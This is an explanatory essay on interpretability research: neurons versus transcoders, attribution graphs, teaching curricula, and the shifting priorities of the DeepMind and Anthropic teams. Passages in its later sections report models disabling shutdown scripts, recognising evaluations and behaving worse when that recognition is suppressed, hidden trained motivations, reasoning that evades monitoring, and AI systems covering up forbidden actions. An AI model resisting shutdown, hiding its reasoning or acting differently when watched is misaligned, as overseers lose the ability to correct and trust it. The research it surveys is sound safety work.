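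They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this test was easy because the alternative was random text. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate each neuron token by token. When the neuron was ablated, these simulations repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired, and only for strong activations.

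| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Whether each neuron pole has one main job | Roughly 90% do |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Loss without the weakest 92.2% of expert activations | Rises by 2.9% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of cases or fewer |
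| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 3 4B | How distinctive the texts that activate a neuron are | Similar to transcoder features at the strongest activations, worse over the full range |

These results do not contradict the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated texts. Gemma's neurons still do so over their full range, and a neuron like the one for "John" could have twenty unrelated triggers and still add one concept. The models have also changed. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs and mixtures of experts, which GPT-2 lacks, favour sparse neurons. *Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 individually readable neurons in GPT-2 and classifies about 3,040 as entangled.

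An attribution graph needs information about both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds, since its incoming edges depend on the first and its outgoing edges on the second. Mixed triggers are less of a problem because the graph covers a single prompt. On a prompt about the Gospels, the "John" neuron gets its input from whatever represents the Gospels, and its other trigger, password crackers, is irrelevant. That trigger would matter for describing the neuron's connections on every prompt.

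### Neurons inside the transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs made from neurons with graphs made from per-layer transcoders and found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such features account for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one, where they make up about 38%.

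The remaining features look less like parts of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's own, a check close to the one Olah had proposed, and found that the agreement came mostly from neuron features. They also retrained transcoders from different random starting points to see which features came back. Of 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features.

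They conclude that only neuron features recur reliably, which is a little too strong. In the transcoder with a million features, 22,000 features recurred, and only 10,500 of those were neuron features. But neuron features made up about three quarters of the recurring features when weighted by activity.

They also revisited the 2025 comparison on Gemma 3 4B. Pruned neurons did badly at first, with a higher reconstruction error than always guessing the average would give. After the researchers trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, although its reconstruction error stayed much higher. They infer that part of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. That may be right, but they trained the correction partly on the same measure that showed it outperforming the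 transcoders, so a fairer comparison would give the transcoders the same correction.

Transcoders still have some advantages. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the target phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers. At practical sizes, graphs from one family of Gemma transcoders had higher replacement scores than neuron graphs, though graphs from another family did not.

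This evidence doesn't directly apply to Haiku's graphs, which use a cross-layer transcoder. A feature that writes to many later layers can't be a copy of one neuron, because a neuron writes to the residual stream only once.

### Objections to the neuron results

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports some blunt replies to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

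A more specific objection is that larger dense models need more neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models.

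Goodfire's 7.8% looks less impressive beside these figures. Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left that expert's neurons untouched. When inneratom-ai included those neurons in the count, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, while a better ranking needed only 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. Nobody has checked whether the same is true of Goodfire's model.

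The rising counts are a serious problem for anyone who wants to read everything a model does on a token. They matter less for a circuit, which has to explain only one answer. Llama's Dallas circuit, for example, needed 257 neurons. The counts are also a reason to use a transcoder. Haiku's has only a couple of hundred active features per token, few enough for a person to examine, but its reconstruction is imperfect.

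testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the results would hold on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. This is a fair question for any method whose purpose is to explain unexpected behaviour. Transcoders have already failed one such test, on the scrambled request for malicious software whose graph ended in error nodes. A neuron graph has no reconstruction errors to hide behind, so it could at least be traced further, but the neurons on scrambled words might have no readable meaning.

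Readable neurons may also have unreadable connections. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that well-trained models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise and the residual stream needs compression more. If this is right, both camps are correct about part of the model. Neurons would still have to communicate through the compressed residual stream, so the interference that led researchers to trace one prompt at a time would remain.

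### What neurons would change in the Claude cases

If neurons are good enough for tracing circuits, the findings about Haiku could hold up even if the method that produced them is abandoned. Llama seems to use Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer Austin, and that claim no longer depends on a transcoder. The separate tracking of a sum's last digit has similar support. Arora and colleagues did not trace planned rhymes or refusals, so the neuron evidence for those cases is much weaker.

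The refusal circuit has some indirect support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Lindsey and colleagues proposed something similar for Haiku, that fine-tuning connects existing knowledge of harm to a refusal. But Shone and Dunlap studied implanted behaviours such as backdoors, not ordinary refusals.

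In the same study, neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering models. They were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, which is a practical reason to keep some trained tools.

Using neurons instead of a transcoder would remove the error nodes and the need to train a transcoder. It would not explain attention, which RelP freezes as the Claude method does, and researchers would still have to label and group the neurons. But it could settle some questions that the Haiku graphs leave open. Neurons can't merge several steps into one, as a cross-layer transcoder can, so a direct edge from "Dallas" neurons to "say Austin" neurons would be better evidence of a shortcut than the same edge between transcoder features.

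All of these studies used open models. Only Anthropic can check Haiku's own neurons, and the carrot couplet would be a good place to start. If Haiku has neurons that add "rabbit" at the newline, suppressing them there should change the end of the next line, as suppressing the transcoder features did.

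## Whether researchers and teachers have switched examples

Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, students read about the Claude cases but practise the method on other models. Nobody seems to have counted how many courses teach each example, so the evidence about teaching comes from a few well-known curricula and guides. Most of them cover the older examples first and then attribution graphs.

### What students meet first

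ARENA is a free curriculum of coding exercises in AI safety. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists five chapters as of August 2026. The largest covers transformer interpretability in 12 sets of exercises. Former participants work at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, so ARENA's examples probably reach many future researchers.

A student who follows ARENA's numbering builds a transformer first and then studies induction heads. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial companion page, explains how students inspect the induction algorithm with TransformerLens, a library that gives access to a model's activations and attention patterns. Set 1.4.1 then uses the IOI task in GPT-2 small to teach activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another. Attribution graphs come next, in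 set 1.4.2.

That set took its present form in early 2026. According to *New ARENA material*, it came from splitting an overlong set on sparse autoencoders. Students write the code that runs the backward passes and calculates the edges, then the code that prunes the graph. They use *circuit-tracer* only after that, to make it easier to work with supernodes and run interventions. Each set takes a day or two.

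The order is optional. The transformer exercises are the only recommended prerequisite for all the new sets, so a student could learn to build attribution graphs without working through IOI. *New ARENA material* also recommends that more students than before use a language model to speed up the work and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Students who do this may get less of the practice that Kuhn thought made exemplars valuable.

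*How ARENA course material gets made* says that the interpretability topics chosen for the course should be active areas of research. It explains that causal tracing, an influential older method, has no exercises partly because research on it had slowed. The new set therefore suggests that ARENA's developers consider attribution graphs an active area. But only one of the eight sets in the 2026 release is about circuits. The others cover subjects such as deception probes, misaligned behaviour, reasoning models and AI agents that investigate other models.

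Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has written much of the field's advice for beginners. His reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, dates from mid-2024, before the Claude case studies were published. By September 2025 he was recommending both old and new material. He tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, including coding activation patching on a simple model such as GPT-2 small. He also suggests asking a language model to write exercises based on the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. He then advises starting projects that last one to five days. He suggests, for example, forming a hypothesis from an attribution graph of Gemma 2B and checking it with another method, such as changing the prompt.

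Nanda advises against using the IOI paper as a template for new research, though. He counts that style of circuit analysis among the field's past fads. Researchers could find the heads responsible for a task but often couldn't get further, because the heads did several jobs and the available tools couldn't separate those jobs. He still thinks the techniques are worth learning, and he doesn't think research with attribution graphs is exhausted. Students who followed his advice would practise on IOI but imitate newer work, whereas Kuhn's students imitate the same problems they learn from.

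University teaching is harder to judge, because nobody has counted syllabuses. At least one university class has devoted a presentation to the *Circuit Tracing* paper by Ameisen and colleagues, while another course has students patch activations on the IOI task in its fifth week. Both examples are therefore in use, but two courses don't show how common either is.

People can also teach themselves from "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", a two-part YouTube series that accompanies the joint replication by Lindsey and colleagues. Viewers who start there may learn about attribution graphs before induction heads or IOI.

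### Redoing the cases on open models

Tools for practising circuit tracing came out two months after the Claude papers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in the company's fellowship programme, and a web version on Neuronpedia. Hanna and colleagues say they built *circuit-tracer* because the existing tools for finding, displaying and checking feature circuits were complex and spread across several libraries.

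On Neuronpedia, a beginner can enter a prompt, get an attribution graph, annotate it and share it without renting a computer. The tools also let users change a feature's activity and see whether the model's answer changes. Anthropic released the tools with some graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed, so students had unsolved problems to try as well as worked ones.

By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. This is good evidence that the tool is easy to use, but it doesn't show how many people made the graphs or how many graphs led to an explanation that survived testing.

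Not all the Claude cases carry over to the small models that beginners use. The Dallas case carries over to Gemma-2-2B, which has "Texas" features and responds to the same kinds of intervention. Neuronpedia also has a Gemma graph for the French antonym prompt. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhyme in the carrot couplet, so that case is a poor exercise on this model. For refusal, Nanda suggests that beginners replicate the single-direction result, which needs no transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms found in small models are often less exciting than Haiku's.

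A student who finds no plan for "rabbit" in Gemma can't use the published Haiku result to check for a mistake, because it describes a different model. A student who redoes IOI uses the same model as the original researchers and can compare every step with their 26 heads. The activation-patching exercise runs on a T4, a modest chip available through Google's Colab service, and requires the student to work out what attention heads do, which a standard attribution graph leaves out. But because the student knows the answer in advance, exploring a new prompt on Neuronpedia is better practice for deciding what an unfamiliar mechanism might be, though a beginner also needs to learn when to distrust the graph.

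### What it costs to train a transcoder

Making a graph takes few resources once someone has trained the transcoders. *circuit-tracer* first supported Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, mostly with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), and later added Qwen3-4B and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a separate library called Attribute. Students who want to study another model may have to train transcoders themselves.

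If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, Draye and colleagues' CLT for Llama-3.2-1B would cost about $340 to train. The larger CLT for Gemma 2, whose training cost Ameisen and colleagues estimated, would cost about $9,600. These figures exclude failed attempts, which are likely because the training settings interact in complicated ways and a bad choice can leave many features that never activate.

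Storage is an obstacle as well as chip time. Saving the activations from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens of text would take more than 130 terabytes. Most groups therefore keep a smaller buffer of activations and refill it during training. Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping the usual shuffling of training data had little effect on the finished transcoder but made training less stable.

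CLTs also take a lot of memory to train, because their decoders are large and all the layers have to train together. A CLT of reasonable size is likely to need several chips at once. PLTs are easier because researchers can train a few layers at a time. In the joint replication, PLTs scored lower than CLTs with a similar number of parameters, but not dramatically lower, so a PLT may be the sensible choice for a student project. Nanda advises beginners to avoid projects that involve training CLTs.

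IOI needs none of this preparation because the parts of its circuit are the model's own attention heads. A student can download GPT-2 small and start patching. Tracing circuits through a model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, would give the newer cases a similar advantage.

### Uptake in research

Some researchers have applied the new method to questions that the Claude papers did not cover. Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how Llama-3.2-1B handles the ambiguous opening "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed, as in "Because the suspect changed the file, he was arrested", or the subject of the next clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded", which omits the comma after "changed".

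Llama has features for tokens that end a clause and for tokens that are a sentence's subject. When Hanna and Mueller changed such features, the model continued the sentence differently. They chose this linguistic problem for its own interest, so their work is better evidence of uptake than another graph of the Dallas example would be.

Other groups have extended the attribution graph method. Mazur and colleagues adapted it to an image generator, He and colleagues replaced attention layers as well as MLPs, and Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge to make transcoder training practical for smaller laboratories. Their work builds on the method more than on any particular finding about Haiku.

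Researchers still often test new tools on GPT-2 small. For the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues trained several kinds of transcoder on it, using 100 million tokens of text for each, and compared their replacement scores on 260 prompts. Results on Llama-3.2-1B were broadly similar, except that per-layer transcoders with an extra linear connection had some advantage on Llama but not on GPT-2, so a conclusion drawn from GPT-2 alone would have been too general.

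GPT-2 also has quirks that can distort measurements. It produces an unusually large internal vector at the first token of a text, which interfered with the replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token in front of each prompt and excluded it from the attribution.

Researchers keep using GPT-2 partly because some of its mechanisms are already known. Goodfire chose greater-than for its replication because an earlier study had worked out the mechanism, so the team could see where the transcoder results differed. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), which compares methods for locating circuits and variables inside models, includes IOI among its tasks. Researchers have to test a new method on a known mechanism before they can trust it on an unknown one, and outsiders can't use the Haiku cases for this.

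There are no good figures for how many researchers work with each example. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 researchers work on reverse-engineering full time. That estimate includes researchers using many approaches besides attribution graphs.

### DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

In December 2025, while the tools were spreading, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest in the field, had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, using whichever methods worked.

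One reason was disappointing progress on sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to lower their reconstruction error while keeping few features active. The error fell, but the team couldn't say what a somewhat lower error allowed anyone to do. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but these classifiers mostly didn't.

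Nanda and colleagues also doubt that complete reverse-engineering is possible. Larger autoencoders recover concepts that smaller ones missed, but some error always remains. Knocking out a component gives unclear results when other components compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. Newer models are harder still to study because they write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, while most interpretability methods were designed for simpler cases.

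Their other reason was that researchers can now study behaviour in models that they could once only speculate about. Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour gave a rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

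Nanda and colleagues think this shows how useful a very incomplete understanding can be. They also mention that the direction might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened, but any such study would benefit from a control with other directions of similar strength.

The DeepMind team investigated another behaviour without needing to look inside the model. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. The evaluator Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even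 with this instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

To avoid fooling themselves, Nanda and colleagues want each project to have a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. For a project about understanding, this can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention, as long as the prediction isn't phrased only in interpretability's own terms. The Texas swap would probably count, unlike a high replacement score, because anyone can check whether Haiku answers "Sacramento".

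They list the discovery of implicit planning in Claude among the field's successes, and say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who has trained CLTs and can easily generate the graphs. They don't consider GPT-2 small, the model used in the older examples, a "robustly useful" setting, because it is so different from current models that a project may only uncover its peculiarities. They think work on it can still be good but has to meet a higher standard.

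### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work and argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler circuits that describe the model more faithfully. He counts his own team's work on training models with sparse connections as part of that progress. He wants to continue partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on.

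In the Sonnet 4.5 example, subtracting a direction changed the model's behaviour, but researchers still had to argue about why. A trustworthy account of the steps between the subtraction and the changed behaviour could show whether the direction affected the model's recognition of the test or its willingness to misbehave.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more broadly that scientists can rarely predict how an important discovery will be useful. By the commenter's argument, Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its likely usefulness within ten years, and a field that requires this justification may miss its best ideas.

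Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They think some fraction of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though their team disagrees about how large that fraction should be. But they believe researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join would probably do more good on a practical problem. They advise setting a time limit, often two weeks, after which researchers should either have something testable or consciously decide to carry on.

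That limit would have hurt at least one project that Nanda and colleagues admire. Researchers mentored by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two exploring what the "Assistant" character in a chat model is, without a clear goal, before they found a direction that seems to represent it. Nanda and colleagues accept this, but note that Lindsey's team has early access to new models, where interesting results are easier to find.

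The two sides disagree more about how to spend time than about evidence. Nanda and colleagues would welcome a complex reverse-engineering method that verifiably beat simpler ones on an important task. Gao would presumably accept such a result too, but he wants to pursue understanding before anyone can name such a task.

### Translating activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences without using an attribution graph. Anthropic presented it as a way to address a weakness of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, whose results only trained researchers can interpret.

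An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which stays frozen and supplies activations. Researchers train the second copy to turn an activation into text and the third to turn the text back into an activation:

activation x → text → reconstructed activation x̂.

Reinforcement learning trains the second and third copies together to improve the score, which depends on how closely x̂ matches x. The idea is that if another model can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain the important information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful text. The descriptions were still readable, and in tests the researchers found that they became more informative during training for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

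Anthropic used NLAs to look for suspicions that Claude didn't express. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the NLA descriptions showed signs that it recognised an evaluation, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The low rate in real conversations is reassuring, because an NLA that tended to mention tests regardless of context would have mentioned them there too.

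The researchers also set up an auditing game in which automated investigators had to identify the hidden motivation that a version of Haiku 3.5 had been trained to have. The motivation showed up in dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, investigators with NLAs identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Those with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

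NLAs can also be wrong. One description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Researchers can catch a mistake like that by reading the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. NLAs also take a lot of compute, since they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe.

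An NLA describes what a model represents at one point, while an attribution graph proposes how one representation leads to another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on Haiku 3.5, so Anthropic could compare the two methods directly by using that NLA to read the model's activity at the newline in the carrot couplet.

Beginners can try NLAs on open models through Neuronpedia, which also hosts the graphs. They will probably find an NLA's sentence easier to start with than a diagram of numbered features, though it is also easier to believe without checking.

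### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey, the Claude case studies' first author, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact.

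One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, methods that inspect their activations become more urgent.

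Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents want to know what the model represented when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision. An attribution graph could in principle help, but the published Haiku graphs each explain a single token, while these incidents involve long sequences of actions.

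Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team will continue some basic research on how models think and generalise.

In its explanation a year earlier, DeepMind gave more weight to disappointing results, while Anthropic gives more weight to the demands of current safety work. Both teams still want to explain behaviour, but building those explanations from a full inventory of a model's parts is no longer their main goal.

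Others think the inventory has recently become more realistic. In October 2026, Cammarata called for "rapid normal science on the network itself". "Normal science" is Kuhn's term for the routine puzzle-solving of a mature field. Cammarata imagines AI agents running experiments on neurons and circuits at large scale. If neurons are as readable as he believes, those agents could start without training a transcoder.
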